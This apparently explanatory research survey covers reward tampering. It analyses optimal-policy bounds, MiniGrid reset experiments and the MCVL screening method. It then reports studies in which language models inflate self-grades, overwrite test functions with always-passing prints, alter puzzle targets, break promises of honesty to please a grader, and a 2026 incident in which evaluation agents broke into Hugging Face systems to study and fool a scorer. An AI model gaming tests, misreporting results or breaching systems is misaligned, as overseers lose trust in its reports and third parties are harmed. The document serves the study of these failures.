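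This makes it risky to keep retraining an agent until it passes a test. If a manufacturer scraps every robot vacuum that rewrites its firmware during the test, it will remove the robots that pursue observed reward, but robots whose goal is to stay in service will pass if they recognise the test.

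## Tests on trained agents in small environments

In a small enough environment, a researcher can work out what an optimal agent would do, train a real agent on the same reward and compare the two. The comparison is most useful when the optimal agent could tamper with its reward but still does its job. If the trained agent neglects the job, its behavior is not optimal, and a researcher would not have predicted it from a correct proof about optimal policies.

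### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, ran this comparison with a reward modelled on appetite. The agent has three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 in every episode and grows by a fixed amount per step. Picking up an object or opening a door empties the corresponding need, and a new view lowers the first need by 0.1. The agent's drive $D$ is the sum of its squared needs $h_k$, and its satiation reward is the fall in drive at each step:

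$$D(h)=\sum_{k}h_k^2,\qquad r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}).$$

Three needs of 0.5 give a starting drive of 0.75.

The agent also receives a reward for completing a task in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. A quick solution earns almost 1, and failure earns 0.

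MiniGrid agents have a "done" action that normally does nothing in these tasks. In the tampering runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero, so an agent that takes it at the first step immediately receives the full 0.75. This is reward-input tampering because the action changes the needs used to calculate the reward.

The reset cannot bring in more than that. Without discounting, the satiation rewards over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

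$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T.$$

Every drive between the first and the last cancels, and a drive cannot be negative, so the total is at most $D_0=0.75$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the terms no longer cancel completely, but collecting them gives

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}=D_0-\gamma^{T-1}D_T-(1-\gamma)\bigl(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\bigr)\le 0.75,$$

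because both subtracted terms are at least zero. The proof allows any sequence of drives, so the bound holds however often the agent presses. For example, suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step. Sixteen steps after a press, each need has grown to 0.1 and the drive to 0.03. That growth has cost the agent 0.03 in reward, and a second press pays back the same 0.03.

An episode that doesn't solve the task therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. If some solution earns more than 0.75, every optimal policy solves the task.

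### The computed optimum

To check whether such solutions exist, Metoyer searched 200 layouts of each task for the shortest solution and replayed it with variations, such as a press at the first step. At the growth rates used in the tampering runs, the best solution on each layout included one or two presses and earned at least 1.46, almost twice the ceiling.

Metoyer also ran value iteration on a simplified seven-by-five DoorKey grid that left out the need for new views and the time limit. When needs grow by 1/160 per step, the optimal agent presses once, at the start, and reaches the goal in 12 steps. When they grow by 1/40, it presses at the start and again just before the goal, which it reaches in 13 steps. Fetching the key and opening the door relieve the needs anyway, so pressing adds only 0.012 to the agent's return in the first case and 0.048 in the second. If each press carries a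 penalty, the optimal agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114 at the slower growth rate or 0.035 at the faster one, and it reaches the goal whatever the penalty.

An analyst with these results could not certify that the agent has no incentive to tamper, because the optimal agent does press the button. But the incentive is tiny, and the analyst could reasonably conclude that the reset is harmless.

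### The trained agents

Metoyer then trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method, for two million steps each. Some runs normalised the learning signal by rescaling it within each small batch of experience. Each entry below is the number of agents out of 20 that learned to solve the task.

| Task | Growth per step | Normalised | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 20 | 1 |
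| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | yes | 20 | 0 |

Across DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents solved the task without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer had predicted that 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor agents would still succeed.

The agents with the reset had plenty of chances to learn about the goal. In DoorKey, all but one reached it at some point, and the median agent first reached it after about 27,000 steps. The agents usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, and their episodes lasted almost to the time limit. When Metoyer replayed the finished policies, the agents collected 93–96% of the satiation ceiling but less than half of what the best solutions earned.

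With normalisation, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey on the task reward alone. Adding the satiation reward raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well cut it to 1, so the satiation reward by itself did not prevent learning in these runs. The same comparison is uninformative for runs without normalisation, because no agent learned the task from the task reward alone.

PPO also learned suboptimal policies when there was no reset. The nine agents that failed DoorKey without a reset kept picking up and dropping the key, which repeatedly relieves one need. At a faster growth rate of 1/20, agents that exploited the reward this way had an average discounted return of −0.94, far below the return from doing the task, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum.

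### What a press has to cost

A designer who knew the optimal agent's threshold might set the penalty for each press slightly above it and expect tampering to stop. Metoyer tested four penalties in DoorKey, all with normalisation and growth of 1/160, so the threshold is 0.0114.

| Cost per press | Optimal agent on the simplified grid | Trained agents that solved DoorKey | Median share of steps spent pressing |
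|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | presses once | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | presses once | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | never presses | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | never presses | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The trained agents recovered at a cost somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer tested no costs in between, so they may have recovered right at the optimal agent's threshold or only at several times that cost. No trained agent faced a cost at growth of 1/40, so the experiments did not test the threshold of 0.035.

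In the full task, a press relieves a third need, so the threshold is probably above 0.0114. Across the 200 layouts, the lowest return from a shortest solution was 1.419, and a press at the start raised it to 1.477. This suggests that a press is worth roughly 0.06, which is still below 0.1.

The higher penalty per press may also have worked for a reason unrelated to the optimal agent's threshold. At a penalty of 0.01, the median agent pressed 27 times per episode and lost 0.27 in reward. At a penalty of 0.1, the same number of presses would lose it 2.7, more than three times the maximum satiation reward. An agent that pressed far more than the optimal one would therefore have had a strong reason to stop.

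With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing, all 20 agents solved the task, whereas Metoyer had expected only 3 to solve it and the other 17 to keep pressing. Seven agents still pressed at least once per episode on average, so a proof that pressing is not optimal at this penalty would not have ruled out pressing by the trained agents, although here the pressing did little damage.

### Pursuit of the reset or failure to learn

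These agents' policies were too close to random to show that they chose the reset over the task. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.946. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four sets of DoorKey agents with the reset. An agent choosing at random would press on one step in seven, or 14.3%. The trained agents pressed less often than that at the slower growth rate (6.1% of steps with normalisation, 9.6% without) and more often at the faster rate (27.0% with normalisation, 18.9% without).

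This behaviour fits neither obvious goal. An agent that aimed only for satiation would press at every step, which keeps its drive at zero and earns exactly 0.75. An agent that maximised its total reward would press once or twice and then go to the goal.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) repeated the test with a reward found by search rather than designed by hand. Two search methods each tried 120 rewards of the same general form, based on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. The searches favoured rewards that helped agents learn two tasks, neither of which included a reset. Metoyer then trained new DoorKey agents on the best reward from one search. Before this test, Metoyer had predicted in a public protocol that learning would collapse, because a reset at the first step would yield a reward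 of 0.64. All 20 agents solved the task when there was no reset, compared with 4 of 20 when there was one.

In the last tenth of training, the agents with the reset pressed on 7.9% of steps, again less often than a random policy, which presses on 14.3%. Metoyer had decided in advance to call the behaviour "wireheading-like" if these agents learned much less well than agents with the task reward alone and the median agent pressed more than once per episode. The agents met both conditions, but Metoyer concedes that the second is weak, because episodes are so long that an agent pressing at random would also meet it.

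The agents responded to the reset. When the same button did nothing, their presses fell to 0.004% of steps. When it reset their needs, they pressed it more often than chance early in training and less often later. But this response is much weaker than a policy organised around tampering would produce. The evidence fits better with the reset causing a failure to learn.

Metoyer offers an untested explanation in the first paper. A random policy presses about 91 times in a 640-step episode, enough to keep the needs low and collect most of the available satiation reward. Because the agent gets relief constantly but hardly ever gets the goal reward, training mostly adjusts the timing of presses. Consistent with this, only 7 of the 77 DoorKey agents that reached the goal but ended up failing had partly learned the task before their success declined. Most had reached the goal by accident and never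 learned from it.

If this explanation is right, removing the incentive to tamper would not have fully solved the problem. The optimal agent gained only 0.012 from pressing at the slower growth rate, yet almost every trained agent failed. The value recursion compares finished policies, so it doesn't account for how easily a learner finds each source of reward by chance, or whether a frequent small reward keeps it from learning to pursue a rare large one.

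Both papers have a single author, and neither has been peer reviewed. In the first, Metoyer ran the value iteration earlier but derived the ceiling and checked the 200 layouts only after all the experiments had finished. Those checks also assume that the agent sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven square of cells. This gap seems less serious than it sounds, because agents without the reset had the same limited view and still solved DoorKey in about 20 steps, earning roughly 1.5 before discounting. The agents with the reset could have followed the same policy.

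A bigger concern is that nearly every run used the same PPO settings, including the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards a policy for staying random. The failed policies were almost random, so a lower coefficient might have given a different result, but Metoyer did not try one. The software also failed to detect door openings during the first episode of each training environment. In the papers' favour, Metoyer registered the predictions before most of the experiments and reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses in the first paper failed.

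### Screening each new experience

The reset agents learned from every reward they received, including those from pressing. *Modification-considering value learning* (MCVL) instead checks suspicious experiences before the agent learns from them. Evgenii Opryshko, Umangi Jain and Igor Gilitschenski introduced the method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. It works with off-policy algorithms that train on stored experience, such as Q-learning.

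The agent starts with a set of stored steps that contain no reward hacking. It uses these to train a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the observed reward for a state and action, and a network $Q_\theta$, which estimates Q-values. It then processes each new step as follows.

1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the step without further checks.
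2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains only on the stored experience and produces the policy $\pi^0$. The other also trains on the new step and produces $\pi^+$.
3. It simulates both policies from the same starting states and scores them with its present networks, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. If $\pi^+$ scores at least as well as $\pi^0$, the agent stores the new step. Otherwise, it discards the step and restarts the episode.

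The score of a simulated run of $n$ steps is

$$\hat G_n=R_\psi(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R_\psi(s_1,a_1)+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}R_\psi(s_{n-1},a_{n-1})+\gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n),$$

and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ over several runs. The main description accepts ties, while the detailed pseudocode requires $\pi^+$ to score strictly higher. This small discrepancy affects any change that leaves the score the same.

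MCVL applies current-reward evaluation to training data. It predicts how the agent would behave after learning from a step and evaluates that behaviour using the current reward, so it resembles the realistic recursion.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has learned that sweeping earns 0.6 and standing idle earns 0. It rewrites its firmware, stands idle and receives 1. The surprising reward triggers a check, which uses the frozen reward model to score two copies of the robot. The copy that learns from this step would rewrite the firmware and idle, scoring 0, while the copy that doesn't would keep sweeping, scoring 6. The robot therefore discards the step.

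MCVL's check judges the behaviour that would follow and does not reject a reward merely because it is surprising. Opryshko and colleagues show this in Box Moving, a corridor where the agent should push a box upwards. In one version, a faulty tile pays 5 points but leads the agent to push the box downwards, and MCVL rejects the steps that would teach it to do so. In another version, collecting the 5 points doesn't interfere with the task, and MCVL accepts all of those steps and learns the best policy.

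### The 2ε guarantee

Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the return of a policy under the intended reward. Suppose the evaluator's score is within $\varepsilon$ of $J^*$ for both policies. If MCVL accepts a step, then

$$J^*(\pi^+)\ge\hat J(\pi^+)-\varepsilon\ge\hat J(\pi^0)-\varepsilon\ge J^*(\pi^0)-2\varepsilon.$$

The middle inequality is the acceptance rule, and the other two follow from the evaluator's accuracy. Accepting a step therefore never makes the predicted policy more than $2\varepsilon$ worse than rejecting it would. By the same reasoning, MCVL never rejects a step that would improve the policy by more than $2\varepsilon$.

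If the vacuum cleaner would idle after the rewrite, its intended return would drop from 6 to 0, so an evaluator with an error below 3 is certain to detect the change. If it would use one step for the rewrite and then continue sweeping, its return would drop only to 5.4, and the error must again be below 0.3 to guarantee detection.

Opryshko and colleagues also bound $\varepsilon$ itself. If the simulation is exact, the reward model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and the Q-values by at most $\varepsilon_Q$, then

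$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R+\gamma^n\varepsilon_Q.$$

Most of the grid-world experiments used $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, for which the bound is about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R+0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. Longer simulations make the result depend less on the Q-values and more on the reward model. The bound is pessimistic because the same evaluator scores both policies and its errors partly cancel.

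The guarantee is of limited use in a certificate for two reasons. It covers one decision at a time and does not bound the total loss from thousands of accepted steps. It also measures $\varepsilon_R$ against the intended reward over every state and action, including tampered states, which are missing from the reward model's initial training data.

### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained ten agents per task and compared them with ordinary agents and an "Oracle", an agent trained directly on the intended reward. MCVL's final performance was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven tasks, while the ordinary agents exploited the false rewards.

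They also trained agents without the check. These agents learned from every step, but used predictions from the reward model, which was frozen after the initial training, instead of the observed rewards. The last column shows how these agents did on the intended task.

| Task | Source of false reward | Frozen reward model without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | a faulty tile pays 5 | matches the Oracle |
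| Absent Supervisor | a forbidden shortcut carries no penalty while the supervisor is away | collapses |
| Tomato Watering | a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | performance drops |
| Rocks and Diamonds | a switch makes rocks pay 10 instead of −1 | matches the Oracle |
| Reacher | holding a robot arm in one spot for 15 steps pays 50 | matches the Oracle |
| Ant | hard footfalls at speed disturb a motion sensor | matches on average, but one agent collapses |
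| HalfCheetah | running fast with a low front end disturbs a speed sensor | matches the Oracle |

In five of the seven tasks, a reward model trained on clean data was enough to prevent the damage. The clearest evidence for the check itself comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten agents without the check did worse than the worst Oracle agent, while MCVL stayed at the Oracle's level. In the Ant task, one agent without the check exploited errors in its frozen reward model, which predicted a return far above anything achievable while the agent's true performance collapsed.

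Further experiments in Box Moving show which parts of the procedure matter. The check did not reliably prevent hacking when it compared policies before and after a single update instead of training two copies for longer. One update barely changes a policy, and by the time the policy does change, the networks used to evaluate it have already learned to value the hack. Discarding every step with a surprising reward also did worse than MCVL because it lost useful experience. Replacing the rewards of rejected steps with penalties made later checks less reliable because the copies learned to avoid the hack and no longer showed what it would lead to.

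### Where the check fails

Opryshko and colleagues report several failures of MCVL. In Absent Supervisor, MCVL detected harmful steps less consistently when the number of supervisors rose from one to ten. This changed only the agent's view of the scene, but the reward model's predictions were very inaccurate on the unfamiliar inputs. Removing two walls after the initial training had a similar effect. When simulations were short, a hacking policy that stood still could outscore an honest one that had to cross low-reward states first. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent could not remove a rock once it had pushed it into the goal area, so the two policies being compared received the same score from that point. The researchers solved this by starting every comparison from the beginning of the episode.

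Tomato Watering is the most relevant case for reward-input tampering. The bucket alters what the agent sees, so a simulation built from the agent's observations would show watered tomatoes everywhere and score the bucket highly, which is the delusion-box problem again. MCVL avoided the bucket only because the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. MCVL scored policies using the environment's true dynamics in every task except Box Moving, where a learned model worked just as well.

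### What the seed data must rule out

Without initial training on clean data, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent. The amount of data can be small, since 300 training steps were enough for all ten agents to avoid the hack in Box Moving. But somebody has to ensure the data are clean. For the grid worlds, the researchers removed the source of false reward and collected data in the modified environment, which requires knowing what to remove. A designer who can identify every route to tampering may be able to block those routes directly.

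The robot-control experiments used data from random behaviour instead. They did not need a modified environment, because an agent moving at random is very unlikely to run fast enough or hold its arm still long enough to trigger the false reward. The same approach would fail in Metoyer's grid worlds, where a random agent presses the reset one step in seven. Random data are free of tampering only when tampering is hard to do by accident, and a designer would have to establish that for each machine.

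Clean data also don't correct a reward that was wrong from the start. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat-racing game as an example. If the reward model has already learned that hitting targets earns points, the check will accept experience that teaches the agent to circle the lagoon, because the evaluator scores it highly.

The check can also make the opposite error and reject a reward change that the owner wants. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner installs the winter update, and the robot receives 1 for standing idle. The check cannot distinguish this step from the one that followed the robot's own rewrite, because both have an idle robot, a dusty floor and a reward of 1 where the model predicted 0. The robot would discard the step and keep sweeping. The experiments did not test a deliberate change of reward by a designer, but this result follows from the acceptance rule. To let the update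 through, the owner would have to retrain the reward model or switch off the check, and the robot's protection would then depend on who else can do the same.

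## Language models trained on reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers or programs that pass tests. The value recursion needs very little change here. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The transition adds that token to the text.

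Suppose there is no discounting and the only reward arrives when the response ends. The value of an unfinished response $s$ is then its expected final reward, and

$$v^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,v^{\pi}(sa),\qquad v^{*}(s)=\max_a v^{*}(sa),$$

where $sa$ is the text with token $a$ added and the value of a finished response is its reward. Leaving out the discount factor causes no trouble here, because responses have a maximum length. The optimal value of a prompt is simply the reward of the highest-scoring response to it. If one response makes a test program report success for any code at all, that response is optimal.

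When a language model can run commands, the state includes more than the text. The reward may depend on the contents of a test file, which the model or another program may have changed. An analyst who treats the text as the whole state makes the same mistake as one who leaves the firmware out of a model of the vacuum cleaner.

### Values without a value network

Many training methods for language models do not estimate these values. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO as subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and usually assigning that score to every token in the response.

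Suppose a model writes eight programs for a hard problem. Seven fail and get a reward of 0, and the eighth rewrites the tests and gets 1. The eighth response then scores about +2.65 and the others about −0.38. Training makes every token of the eighth response more likely, including any harmless comment at the top. If all eight had failed without tampering, every score would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

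A model trained this way has no table of Q-values to inspect, so engineers can't measure a Bellman residual or read off the action gap. But its policy still has Q-values, and engineers can estimate them by sampling. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) estimates a token's value by comparing the reward that follows it with the reward that follows the alternatives the model might have chosen. In the paper's experiments, repeated GRPO updates on the same batch steadily widened the gap in value between the tokens they favoured and those they suppressed. Training can therefore separate higher-value tokens from lower-value ones without a value network.

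An auditor could apply the same method to tampering by taking a transcript in which the model has just opened the test file and comparing continuations that edit the file with continuations that don't. The result would describe the model's current policy, so if the model is still bad at tampering, tampering will look worthless, even though a slightly better model might gain a lot from it.

The recursion can also help design a training method without a value network. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to write each token's advantage (how much better the token is than the model's average choice) as the difference between the values of successive states. Over a whole response, these differences add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, because the intermediate values cancel.

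### Which links an engineer can check

A language model may receive no reward once it is deployed. A Bellman-style analysis then assigns no value to its actions, unless the analyst assumes a grader that scores them. A proof about the training reward can still show what training favoured, but evidence about the trained model is needed to link that to its behaviour after deployment.

The links that concern training are in some ways easier to check than they were for the robot. When a program computes the reward, engineers can read the objective in its code and test whether the model can reach the channel. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes such a test for coding environments, where models could pass by finding leaked solutions or downloading a version of the software that already contained the fix. Xiaomi's engineers cleaned up the environments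 and had a separate "hack agent" look for remaining weaknesses. They tightened the restrictions and reran the agent until it found no successful exploit in any environment. This is useful evidence about the first link, but it depends on the hack agent's skill, and a model that improves during training may find exploits the agent missed.

Blocking access to the reward channel doesn't help if the test is weak. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the reward program checks only the last pair. An answer with only that pair right earns as much as a fully correct one. Nothing has interfered with the channel, so a proof that the model has no incentive to tamper would be correct but would not prevent this failure.

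### Models that grade themselves

Some training methods give the model part of the reward channel by asking it to judge its own work. Africa and Ting (2026) analysed the case where that judgement becomes the reward in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They model this as a decision process with hidden states, in which the agent's reward depends only on its observations. A task action can change the observations only by changing the world, while a manipulating action $a_w$ can change them directly.

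They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that $a_w$ is available in every state and always yields an expected reward of 1, and that no task action yields more than $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Manipulating at every step is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy can get. A task action yields at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, so

$$Q^{*}(s,a_w)-Q^{*}(s,a)\ge 1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

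for every state, every task action $a$ and every discount factor below 1.

The vacuum cleaner meets these conditions if it has tape within reach and receives a reward of 0.6 for a step of sweeping. Taping is worth 10 and sweeping once before taping is worth 9.6, a difference of $1-0.6=0.4$. The manipulation yields its reward immediately, so a short-sighted method such as MONA would not remove the incentive. The gap closes if the agent can do the task perfectly, since $r_{\text{task}}$ is then 1.

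When a language model sets its own reward, its action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions. In Control, the model only answered, and an external score of the answer set its reward. In Honest, it also graded itself, but the external score still set the reward. In Selfgrade, its own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade sets the reward.

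The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. For the summaries, accuracy was the ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Each run had 500 rounds of REINFORCE over 100 examples.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward (the Selfgrade condition), its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade had no effect on reward, so over half of the inflation was present without that incentive. Some of that 0.55 may come from ROUGE, which can give a good summary a low score for using different words from the reference. On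 the other two tasks, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative.

These results agree with the lemma's main prediction, that a model with control of its reward will learn to give itself high grades. Africa and Ting also conclude that ambiguous tasks make the problem worse, citing inflation of only about 0.20 in Selfgrade on film reviews. That comparison is weaker than it looks because inflation can never exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that got 80% of the reviews right and always gave itself full marks would have an inflation of exactly 0.20.

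The lemma also doesn't predict whether the model will stop doing the task. Once the grade is 1, a correct answer and nonsense earn the same reward, so both are optimal. Llama mostly abandoned the task, while Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic and still inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as additive sources of reward. But accuracy earned no reward in Selfgrade, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do arithmetic and training didn't penalize correct answers.

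Inflating a grade is about the easiest form of reward-input tampering, and Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two fairly small models. They also warn that taking the grade out of the reward may not stop a more capable model from inflating its grades, since it could do so to gain people's trust or to influence whether they deploy it. A recursion over the training reward would not include either motive.

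### Models that can edit their tests

Denison and colleagues studied reward tampering in language models in 2024 by deliberately giving the models a way to tamper, and later experimenters have adopted this approach. Wu and Tang (2026) used it in *From Rebound to Remedy* to test two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt suggested it.

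Both models tried to overwrite the tests from the first steps of GRPO training, but they usually failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests they wrote. After about ten steps they switched to solving the problems without tampering, with little success. After about 25 steps they resumed tampering, this time replacing the tests with print statements that always passed, and this behaviour became dominant. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model.

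If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ and its programs always compile, honest work has an expected reward of $0.5+3q$. Successful tampering earns 3.5, so the incentive to tamper is $3(1-q)$, which shrinks as the model improves but reaches zero only when the model never fails. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to tampering, even though an optimal policy would have tampered wherever an honest attempt was likely to fail. Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, did return to tampering.

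GRPO is a plausible explanation. If all the other responses in a group pass honestly, a response that tampers gets the same reward as the rest, and training doesn't reinforce it. If the others fail, the tampering response gets a large positive score. Wu and Tang tested the role of honest reward by limiting how many correct responses could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to tampering.

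Wu and Tang also used pairs of sentences unrelated to programming to derive directions in the models' internal activity for taking shortcuts, for deception and for awareness of evaluation. The shortcut direction correlated most strongly with tampering. They take this to suggest that the models were mostly opportunistic and weren't planning around the evaluator. The evidence is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat every edited test as a sign that the model is pursuing reward.

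*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment that separates the two kinds of tampering. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another contains the test. Rewriting the test is reward-function tampering. Changing the numbers or the target is reward-input tampering, because the test stays the same but receives false information about the puzzle. The researchers can compute the intended reward exactly by checking the answer against the original puzzle.

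Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat when trained with GRPO. All eight could earn the full reward by tampering, so the optimal policy would have been a poor predictor of how the other six behaved. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on over 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

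When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and a value recursion can't be used to predict which one a model will find.

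### Effects outside the training task

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported tampering that did not require a specially built environment. Khalifa and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models manipulate the test harness, the software that runs the tests, in production training environments. The effects can also spread beyond coding. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the finding that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training.

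Overriding a harness is tampering, but researchers also study this spread using hacks that are not tampering. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. One hack is to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, which exploits a weak test but does not alter the reward channel. Another is to end the program before the test checks anything. This is closer to reward-input tampering, because the program's exit falsely signals success even though the test code is unchanged.

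The paper concludes that training the model on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour does not prevent the wider misalignment. If hacks of the first kind are enough to cause that misalignment, a certificate against tampering will not rule it out, even when the certificate is correct about the reward channel.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The last step in certification requires evidence about what the trained model pursues. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for one possibility, that the model does whatever it believes the grader rewards. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about the grader, one claim per copy, and compare how the copies behave. They keep the claims out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise the test.

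In one experiment, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. The researchers tested two checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The later checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Training had therefore made the model's behaviour depend much more on its beliefs about the grader, at least in this task.

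They also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its rewards. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This evidence makes a recursion over observed reward a more credible guide to these particular checkpoints, but it doesn't settle whether reward becomes a policy's goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a robot that wants observed reward and a robot that wants to stay in service could both qualify. OpenAI similarly says that metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario it is in, may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental. The promise experiment also gave the model no opportunity to tamper, so it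 measured willingness to please the grader but not willingness to take control of it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what the agents were trying to do and found that about 700 took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Nearly all were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

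METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. AI systems assigned these labels from the agents' written reasoning, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

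The agents were trying to fool or tamper with the scorer, so the incident is relevant to tampering incentives, but several goals could explain their interest in the scorer. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, so a passing score was the only form of success left to them. An agent could have studied the scorer because it wanted to finish its assignment, without valuing reward in general. Some agents were also carrying out assignments from other agents.

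Other behaviour fits poorly with an agent that maximises its own score. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to give others information, and wrote that they were doing it to help their peers. This evidence is mixed, because several of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced any of this behaviour, so we can't infer from it which goal, if any, reward had reinforced.

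The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had found a way to produce answers that it would have accepted, and METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. A value calculation based on the real scorer would have predicted that an agent seeking a passing score would submit its answer and stop. To predict what these agents did, an analyst would have needed to model the scorer as the agents believed it to be.
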